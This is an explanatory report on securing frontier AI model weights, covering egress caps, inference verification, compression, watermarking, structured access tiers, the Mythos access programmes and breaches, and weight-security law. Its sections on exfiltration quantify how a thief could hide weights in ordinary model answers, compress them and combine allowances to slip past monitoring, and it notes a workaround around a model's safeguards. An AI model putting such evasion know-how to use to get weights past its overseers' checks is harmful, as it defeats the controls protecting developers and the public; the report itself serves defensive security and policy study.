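### Why experts disagree about the limits

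The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 had a "heated debate" about capping output. Some thought it extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

Both sides may be right, one about research servers and the other about public services. For researchers who need to run their own code next to the weights, RAND suggests capping total output at less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. In its example, a server can send out 400 kilobytes an hour, so a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to leave. Rinberg guesses that OpenAI's customers receive data at about 100,000 times that rate, so no public service could work under such a cap.

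Even strict limits on each person can let out a lot of data if many people have an allowance. RAND suggests giving approved researchers a gigabyte a month each, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. One researcher would need 83 years to take out a terabyte, but an intruder with all 50 logins would need only 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful part of the file is at most a tenth of its apparent size, which would cut the 20 months to two or less.

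### Estimating how long a theft would take

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, offer a simple formula for the number of days a thief would need to steal the weights. They assume the thief can't enter the building but has taken over a server that holds the weights. Because the developer inspects everything that leaves, the thief has to hide the data in ordinary answers sent to accounts the thief controls.

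T = M / (c × E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, c is the factor by which the thief can compress it, and E is the amount of data sent to each user per day. N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the theft takes T days and the developer has a chance p of noticing it on any given day, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T.

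Brown and colleagues apply this to a model of roughly GPT-4's size, which they put at 3.6 terabytes. They assume that the thief controls at most 200,000 accounts and can use at most 10% of the output those accounts receive. With these upper limits, the formula gives the following times:

| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Days to take the full file | Days if the file is 16 times smaller |
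|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 | 375 |
| Text and one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 | 7 |
| Text, an image and half an hour of speech | 30 megabytes | 6 | 0.4 |
| All of these and half an hour of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Adding one image a day to the output shortens the time needed to steal the weights more than shrinking the file by a factor of 16 does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on different machines from those that assemble images, sound and video for users, so that little more than text has to leave the machines with the most sensitive weights.

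If users receive only text and the developer has a 0.1% chance per day of noticing, the thief has about a 0.2% chance of getting the full file out undetected. If the thief shrinks the file first, the chance is 69%. The formula treats the daily chance of detection as fixed, although a thief who sends more data each day is presumably easier to notice. It also leaves out the risk that the developer notices the computing needed to shrink the file.

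### Checking the answers

An egress limit depends only on the amount and rate of traffic. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* contrasts such limits with systems that examine the content, for example by rerunning requests on other machines and comparing the results. This second approach, called inference verification, can greatly reduce the amount of data a thief can hide in the model's answers.

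It works because a language model's output is mostly reproducible. A model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If someone reruns the model on the same request with the same seed, it chooses the same token about 98% of the time. Most of the differences come from rounding errors, which vary with the order in which a chip adds up numbers. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of the tokens, and few of those changes will look like the effect of rounding errors.

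*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a system in which the developer logs every request, answer and seed. A separate, trusted machine takes a random sample from the log, recomputes the answers and flags any token that an honest server would have been unlikely to produce. Checking an answer is several times faster than generating it, because the machine can process all the tokens at once. The developer also needs to check only a sample, as long as an intruder can't predict which answers will be in it.

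The researchers tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity without being flagged. This is the limit for an ideal attacker, so a real one would probably manage less.

Rinberg and colleagues report two inconsistent false-positive rates. The rate is below 10^-2, or 1%, in their summary, but 10^-2%, or 0.01%, in their list of contributions. For a million honest tokens, the first would mean up to 10,000 false flags and the second about 100. A developer would need to know which is right before deciding whether to block flagged answers automatically or just record them.

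The bound also assumes that the intruder doesn't control the checking machine or the log, and has no other way to send signals, such as varying the time between messages. A developer would have to protect the checking machine from whoever broke into the main one. The checking machine is easier to protect because it doesn't have to serve customers and can stay almost completely isolated. The tests covered only text, so they don't show how well the method would work for images or video.

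### A worked example

Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and its servers send out 1,000 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use all of that traffic would need one day to steal the model. If verification limits the thief to 0.5% of the traffic, or 5 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 200 days. If the thief can also make the file 16 times smaller, it takes 12.5 days. The figures in the last column are based on a 1% chance each day that the developer notices the theft.

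| Situation | Days needed | Chance that the thief stays unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit only | 1 | 0.99 |
| With verification | 200 | 0.13 |
| With verification, file 4 times smaller | 50 | 0.61 |
| With verification, file 16 times smaller | 12.5 | 0.88 |

Slowing the theft to 200 days would help even if nobody noticed it, because open-weight models would probably have caught up with the stolen model by the time the thief had the whole file. If the theft took only 12.5 days, the thief would still get a leading model.

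The 200-fold improvement assumes that the thief could otherwise use all the outgoing traffic. Brown and colleagues assume that at most 10% of an answer can carry hidden data, so a ceiling of 0.5% makes the theft only about 20 times slower.

### How far a thief could shrink the file

The figure of 16 comes from a very small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with 1.5 billion weights. Brown and colleagues made it about 16 times smaller, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. When they shrank a model with 7 billion weights to roughly a tenth of its size, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. They put much less effort into restoring the larger model's performance, however, so its size may not explain the bigger drop.

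There are signs that large models might shrink further. A compressed version of Llama-3-70B stayed numerically close to the original at a 160th of its size, but it was not fully tested to see whether it still worked. Nobody has shown that a frontier model would remain useful after such compression.

How much a thief can shrink the file also depends on the developer's storage format. The factor of 16 is relative to a file that uses 16 bits per weight. Kimi K3 already uses four, so the same method could make its file only about four times smaller, and the theft in the example would take 50 days. RAND's advice to assume a much smaller file is still sensible, because losing the model to an underestimated thief would be worse than wasting some effort.

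Brown and colleagues trained a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this made the compressed file only 3% to 10% larger. They also studied changing the weights regularly, without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. They found a way for an attacker to realign a single layer easily, but recovering a whole model looked much harder.

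### Sending less to customers

Developers can also compress the answers they send to customers and lower the cap accordingly. Greenblatt suggested keeping a weaker model, one the developer could accept losing, on both sides of the capped connection. The protected machine then has to send only what the weaker model can't predict. Rinberg estimated that this could stretch a theft that would take one day to between 5 and 10 days without changing the answers, or to about 20 days if the strong model first rewrote them more briefly.

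Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested a more extreme version. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted a problem and sent ten yes-or-no questions to the stronger Claude Opus, which returned only the ten answers. On the easier tests, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had got wrong and a stronger model had got right. But on algebra problems it did just as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the benefit came from checking its work. The method is too unreliable for a commercial service.

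Compressing a model's answers would let the developer lower its cap on outgoing data, but ordinary compression would not make up for a thief's ability to compress the weights. If the developer lowered the cap tenfold and the thief made the file 16 times smaller, a theft that would otherwise take one day would take about 15 hours.

### Watermarks that identify a stolen copy

A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that shows where a copy came from. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit code that could record the time and the data centre or server. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip, and they could still read the whole code after training the model further on 1.2 million tokens. They tested only that layer and did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, which a thief would presumably make.

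If a stolen model appeared online, the developer could use a watermark to identify which site had leaked it and when, and could present the watermark as evidence in court. The watermark wouldn't undo the leak, just as it didn't when Mistral's watermarked model leaked. It is also little use against a state that keeps its copy secret, because the developer would have no file to examine.

### Routes that the limits do not cover

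An egress limit doesn't stop an insider or a burglar from carrying the weights out on a drive, and it doesn't protect a forgotten backup on a machine without a limit. It also needs exceptions, because developers have to send complete copies to new data centres. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each of these transfers.

Every site that holds the weights needs its own cap on outgoing data, but an intruder who breaks into several sites can combine their allowances. If ten sites can each send out 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder with access to all of them could take a different tenth of a one-terabyte model from each and have the whole file within a day.

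An intruder could also leave the weights in place and run the model on the developer's own machines. Redwood Research considers this less bad than theft, though still a serious problem. Inference verification does nothing against distillation either, since someone copying the model this way collects genuine answers, which would pass the check.

Rate limits might also stop being practical if much smaller models gained abilities too dangerous to spread, RAND warned. At 1,000 gigabytes a day, a 50-gigabyte model could leave in a little over an hour. With verification, the same model would take ten days, or less if the thief could shrink it first.

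## Letting people use a model without giving them a copy

Egress limits and structured access are both possible because customers need a model's answers, not its weights. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls and sets terms for each user, giving users it has vetted more capabilities or fewer restrictions. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the idea when GPT-3 was the best-known example.

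Shevlane points out that a weights file is both information that people can copy and alter and a tool that they can use. Releasing only part of the information rarely gives a developer the control it wants. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users either couldn't run the chatbot or found substitute code online and could then do anything with it. Hosting a model lets people use the tool without getting the information, which Shevlane compares to giving them a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

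A host needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from escaping those rules by altering the model or building their own version. Use controls can be built into the model or enforced outside it. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medicine from the training data, or it could turn away customers who want a diagnosis tool. Turning them away leaves the model's medical knowledge available to everyone else. OpenAI had rules of this kind for GPT-3. It allowed some uses, such as picking keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

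### The grades of access

| What the developer offers | What the user gains | What the developer can see and stop | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished results only | A repair or a security alert | Everything, since the user can't write prompts | Little beyond the result |
| Plain queries | Answers to permitted requests | Requests and answers; it can close the account | Harmful answers; material for distillation |
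| Fine-tuning through the developer | A version adapted to the user's data | The training examples and later use; it can delete the version | The same, from a model whose refusals may be weaker |
| Research access to internal signals | The model's intermediate calculations | Each experiment; it can end the project | Clues to the weights themselves |
| Fewer restrictions for checked organisations | Abilities the public version blocks | Requests and answers, if it keeps them; it can restore the restrictions | Dangerous answers, if a user or intruder misuses the account |
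| Weights on the customer's hardware | Data that never leaves the building, and perhaps offline use | Only what the protected software reports; it can refuse to renew a key | The whole model, if someone defeats the hardware |

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product, introduced in August 2026, that uses the company's Mythos 5 model to scan a customer's code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers never prompt Mythos, so they can't ask it for an exploit. But a description of an unrepaired flaw could still help an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they are responsible for.

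For fine-tuning, Shevlane suggested that the developer vet each proposed change. Reading the training examples isn't enough, because even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. But the developer can test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it, and the filters around the model still apply.

Research access to internal signals is harder to provide. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes a number. That is 2 megabytes per token, about 500,000 times as much data as the text itself. The signals for a 1,000-token passage would fill 2 gigabytes, twice the monthly allowance that RAND suggested for an approved researcher. The signals might also reveal weights. A researcher who sees the 10,000 numbers that enter a simple multiplication step and the numbers that come out could in principle solve for every weight in that step, using 10,000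 sufficiently varied tokens.

Shevlane proposes bringing the researcher's analysis to the model instead of giving the researcher a copy. The researcher uploads a program, and the developer runs it on the model and sends back only the results. The developer has to check that the program doesn't copy the weights and that the results don't contain them.

### Weights on the customer's own hardware

Some users can't depend on a connection to the developer. Shevlane gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to work without a signal. Earlier methods for protecting a model on someone else's machine included making it so sensitive that any change to its weights ruins it, and training it to work well only with a secret key. Shevlane called local protection "an uphill struggle" compared with hosting. Confidential computing makes local protection more likely to work, because the chip can limit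 decryption of the weights to approved software.

The longer a customer can use the model offline, the longer the developer may have to wait to revoke access. If the chip has to renew its key with the developer every day, both limits are one day. If the key lasts a year, both are a year. Even after the key expires, the customer can keep the encrypted file until somebody finds a flaw in the chip, and has the time and physical access to attack it that an intruder in a data centre lacks. Researchers have often extracted secrets from protected chips, so offline use doesn't seem worth the risk today for a sensitive model.

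Anthropic meets some of the same needs without handing over the weights. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that vetted government security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud. GovCloud is a separate part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate and that can handle data covered by US arms-export rules. An agency can use the model in an environment its rules permit, but it doesn't hold the weights, so it can't run the model if Anthropic or Amazon withdraws it.

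### How Anthropic widened access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with no plan to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for security flaws, and they shared up to $100 million of free use. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

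On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, in more than 15 countries and in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme then covered about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of those.

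In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to release such abilities to everyone, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls "robust enough for a general release". The change is less abrupt than it looks, because Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it launched Fable 5 with strong ones that it knew were imprecise. They sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, whether or not the requests were dangerous. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

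Imprecise safeguards are hardest on security staff and biologists, whose ordinary work can look like misuse. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams less restricted versions of weaker models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, describes the three tiers of the combined programme:

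| Tier | Who may qualify | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, finding and confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test, but not deploying ransomware |
| Specialized Access | A small group that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Also tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and bank transfers, with the fewest blocks |

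Anthropic tested the tiers' safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, with five attempts at each of ten multi-stage hacking exercises. For ordinary customers, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on the same benchmark, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, so Defense Access seems to unlock only a small part of the model's ability to carry out attacks. The exercises don't measure how often the safeguards still interrupt legitimate work.

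Cybersecurity organisations can apply through this programme for access to Mythos 5.2, which was released in November, and biomedical researchers can apply through a separate one. In June Anthropic planned to give biologists a version that kept its safeguards against hacking and lifted only those on biology and chemistry. Dividing access by field is sensible because someone who steals a biology laboratory's login then gets access to fewer dangerous abilities.

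OpenAI arranged access to GPT-5.5 similarly. Everyone got the default model. Verified defenders could get more precise safeguards for tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. A more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialised work such as authorised simulated attacks, and came with stronger identity checks and tighter account controls. Both companies therefore distinguish mainly between studying flaws and attacking systems. Anthropic adds a tier for infrastructure whose failure could kill people.

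Anthropic's programme has produced a lot of defensive work. Some of its early participants reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. At the consultancy Booz Allen, one analyst reviewed eight production systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. However, Anthropic describes checking and repairing flaws as the bottleneck.

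There is less evidence about misuse. The hacking cases in Anthropic's September threat report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, all involved Claude models weaker than Fable and Mythos (Anthropic, 2026). But the public had access to Fable for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices.

### Who decides who gets access

The developer decides who is trustworthy, which gives it power over people who may need the model badly. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A hospital software company that didn't get access had to defend itself with weaker tools than its larger competitors had.

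Shevlane anticipated this objection and gave two replies. First, giving everybody a copy lets each person use the technology, but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Second, people who are already powerful often gain the most from a technology that everyone can have. Handcuffs are widely available, for example, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee with a copy of surveillance software can't require the boss to be monitored with it.

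The second reply works better for surveillance than for hacking, where a lone attacker needs no authority. The first is sound, but it supports public rules about access and does little to justify a company making the rules itself. Shevlane accepts this and suggests that governments or independent bodies set the standards. Anthropic has said that an independent body might be the ideal home for projects like Glasswing in the medium term. So far, the US government has been the main outside influence on Anthropic's decisions, which may not reassure some foreign applicants.

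### The contractors' key

Companies that train models hire outside firms whose workers rate answers and write test questions. The contractors who got into Mythos Preview in April 2026 worked at such firms. They had obtained an API key, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it may use a model. The key worked on Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to The Next Web, the model was running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off the contractors within 90 minutes of learning of the breach and closed the route the same day.

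After that, the contractors couldn't send Mythos Preview another request. If they had copied the weights, they could still be running the model today, even with the key disabled. But anyone who had used those two weeks of access to write an exploit would still have it. The harm from an access breach is limited by how long it lasts and how much the intruder can ask. Quick detection matters more than quick repair, because the ninety-minute repair was less than half a percent of the two weeks.

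Hosting also lets a developer investigate failures afterwards, as Anthropic did with a larger one on its feedback platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons filters didn't run on any traffic from those platforms. About 50,000 people, vetted only by outside firms, had some 133 million exchanges with Claude models. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped them from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic conceded that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the firms.

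Because Anthropic still had the conversations, it could use another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Nobody could review the use of a stolen copy this way. Still, the filters had failed for eleven months before anyone noticed, and Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about.

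Long-lived API keys are a weakness because they work for anyone who has them. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that organisations with Defense Access must stop using API keys by 15 December 2026 and switch to phishing-resistant logins.

### What hosted access cannot replace

A hosted model can't be used on a ship without a connection or in a laboratory that keeps its computers off the internet. Changing the terms of access wouldn't help these users. They need a copy, which for now means an open-weight model or a protected copy on their own hardware.

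Keeping requests private from the developer conflicts with monitoring them for misuse. Anthropic keeps requests to its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, because an attack can consist of many requests that each look harmless. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic caught several intruders using a customer's stolen account against that customer, and that it could do so only by comparing requests over time. But a security team's requests describe unrepaired flaws in its own systems, so storing them creates a valuable target for attackers.

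Anthropic's planned compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would leave requests and answers in storage the customer controls and run automated checks on them there. It was not yet available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. In the meantime, some customers with existing agreements that Anthropic would retain nothing could keep those agreements. The plan would reduce what Anthropic holds, but customers would still have to let Anthropic's software read every request and answer.

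Hosted users also depend on the developer and its government to keep the service running. When Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 under the June order, the organisations it had just judged most in need of a defensive tool lost access to one. Anthropic later restored the model to "a set of US organizations", although Glasswing had partners in more than 15 countries. The Korean summary describes the next version, Mythos 5.1, as open only to certain vetted US organisations until October. A power company outside the US that had planned its security work around Mythos would have had good reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup, even a weaker one.

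A contract can require a developer to give notice before changing or retiring a model, but it can't override a government order. A developer could also leave a copy of the model with a trustee, who would keep the service running for customers if the company went bankrupt, but then there would be one more copy to guard.

### Access for researchers

A developer can let scientists repeat an experiment years later by keeping old versions of its models running. This takes hardware that could serve paying customers, so few developers will do it for long unless someone pays them or requires it.

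Shevlane proposed that governments require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access to study how their models work. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends privileged access for academics, under standard procedures that a body such as the US National AI Research Resource could write. Standard procedures would make it harder for a company to favour friendly researchers, and would help people at less famous universities, whose requests might otherwise go unanswered. The paper leaves open how to share access fairly and who should be responsible for misuse.

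Shevlane also suggested a central service that would host many developers' models, with its own experts deciding who may use each model and how. A university laboratory that can't afford to run a hosted service could then share a model without publishing it. But the service would hold the weights of every model on it, so one successful break-in could expose them all.

For work that needs the weights themselves, a developer or a public body could run a secure facility. Researchers would work there on isolated machines, without their own devices, and staff would inspect any results before releasing them. Statistics offices already let researchers study confidential records this way. The arrangement would suit an experiment that needs full access for a few weeks, but it would suit exploratory research much less, because people who try dozens of ideas a day can't wait for someone to approve each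 result. Another team that wanted to check the findings would also have to apply for its own visit.

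## What laws and governments require of those who hold weights

OpenAI and Anthropic chose most of the protections around their weights themselves, and the law requires less. The European Union requires adequate security for the most capable models. California requires large developers to publish and follow a security plan of their own design, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. None of these laws prohibits publishing weights or sets a standard as specific as RAND's security levels. The US government intervened most strongly in June 2026, when it used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two hosted models.

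### The EU's security duty

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models about as capable as the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines that hold it. These duties are enforceable from 2 August 2026, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

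The Act doesn't define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show it another way. A signatory must name the kinds of attacker its security should withstand, including insiders and outside criminals. It must also keep a register of every place where it stores weights, encrypt them and limit who can reach them, or take other measures that achieve the same aims. But the Code doesn't specify how sophisticated an insider the security must stop, and critics attacked Anthropic's own standard on the same point.

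Signatories to the Code must report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. Their duty to protect a model's weights ends when they publish or securely delete the weights. The duty doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption makes sense, because stealing such a model gains the thief little. But open-weight models catch up so quickly that many frontier models would fall outside the Code's security measures within a year of launch.

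The Act also applies to developers who publish their weights. It exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. A company that offers such a model in Europe must assess and reduce the risks, and it has to do most of this before release because it can't fix the copies afterwards.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework. According to the law firm DWT (2025), the framework must describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

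New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses almost the same words about weights. It doesn't define "unreleased", so it doesn't say whether the clause covers a model like Fable 5.2, which is on sale to the public but whose weights Anthropic has not released. The clause presumably does, because otherwise it would leave out the models thieves would most want.

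Both states let a developer choose its own security measures and can then fine it for not following them. A developer that commits to only modest measures can therefore comply easily. Developers can also redact parts of their frameworks for security reasons. In New York, they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

The reporting rules have a large gap. Under SB 53, a theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death, bodily injury" (quoted in Goodwin, 2025) or another disaster that the law covers. New York has the same condition. If a foreign state stole a model and kept its copy secret, the developer would not have to report the theft under that clause. Even if the thief posted the weights online, the duty to report would begin only once such harm occurred. An earlier report would be far more useful, because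 defenders could start preparing before criminals had learned to use the model.

The condition does spare officials from handling many reports of minor breaches. Legislators may also have worried that attackers would learn from the reports which companies were vulnerable, but New York already exempts such reports from its public-records law. A duty to confidentially report any confirmed copying of a frontier model's weights would produce few reports and close most of the gap.

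| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force; enforceable since August | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Security of weights | Adequate protection; the Code lists measures | The developer publishes and follows its own plan | The developer publishes and follows its own plan |
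| Reporting a theft that has injured nobody | Within 5 days, for signatories of the Code | Not required | Not required |
| Reporting a theft that has caused death or injury | Within 5 days, for signatories of the Code | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |

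California's deadlines come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The American fines are small for companies of this size, and a developer unwilling to spend $100 million a year on security is unlikely to do so to avoid a $1 million fine. The duty to publish a plan may have more effect, because customers, investors and journalists can compare companies' plans and ask why one is weaker.

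In New York, making a model available for copying counts as deploying it, so a large developer that publishes weights has to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the same day. But it can release the weights whatever the assessments found, as long as it follows its own framework.

### Attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to pre-empt or penalise state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome, as DWT explains. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to act. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. That law doesn't concern weights, but winning the case might encourage a challenge to SB 53. Pillsbury also described a bipartisan draft bill that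 would set federal rules and temporarily suspend certain state AI laws.

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that SB 53 was still in force in July and that the Illinois legislature had passed a similar law in May. In August the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* was still urging Congress to begin work on a federal framework. Under the RAISE Act, New York can let a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, so a good federal law wouldn't have to override the state's.

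### American policy on publishing weights

The US government has considered restricting open weights several times but has not done so. In a July 2024 report on the risks and benefits of publishing powerful models, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for warning signs and remain able to act later.

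In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but didn't cover published weights. A company therefore needed a licence to send its weights privately to a customer in some countries, but not to post the same file publicly. The rule makes more sense as protection against theft and careless transfers, since a developer that wanted to profit from a closed model was unlikely to publish it. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

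Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for more investment in open models, according to Just Security. His executive order of June 2026 states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing for the "publication, release, or distribution" of new models. So as of late 2026, no federal rule generally prohibits an American company from publishing its weights.

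The government could still try to stop a particular release. Export rules mostly exempt published information, but officials may be able to control weights that the developer has not yet published. A letter sent as late as the day before the release might work, if the courts accepted it, but it would be too late once the weights were out.

### The order of 2 June

Before 2026 the government had some access to new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes agreements that let NIST, a federal standards agency, examine major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April made officials want more access.

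*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days, before giving them to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. The order makes the government's access subject to rules on cybersecurity and insider risk. It doesn't specify whether officials would use the model on the developer's machines or receive a copy, which would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

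### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Officials would decide on licences case by case. 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's copy of the letter, says that Lutnick cited a law on civilian technology that foreign militaries might use for intelligence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

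The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even if both people are in the same office in San Francisco. Some of Anthropic's engineers therefore lost access to the models they worked on. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born, but those who had become American citizens would not have been affected.

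Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. According to the company, this had turned up only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a workaround. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official gave Fox Business a different account, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the model. The evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how serious the weakness was.

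Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June he lifted the restrictions altogether. He wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, DW reported, the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. It had also added safeguards against the weakness that Amazon researchers had identified. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

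The order influenced other companies too. On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that the administration approved a broad release on 8 July. The think tank calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government.

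De Mooy (2026) wrote that the agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August and that the White House decided to keep it secret. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models it covers, or whether a developer that takes part may share its model with other governments. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the hacking tests would help developers train for them and might help attackers. But the government could publish the rules on who decides, how long they may take and how a company can appeal without helping developers train for the tests or helping attackers.

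### Why the order worked

The order of 12 June worked because Anthropic ran every copy that its customers used. Officials had to reach only one company, and Anthropic could comply by no longer answering requests, without anyone having to find or delete copies. When the government changed its mind 18 days later, Anthropic switched the models back on.

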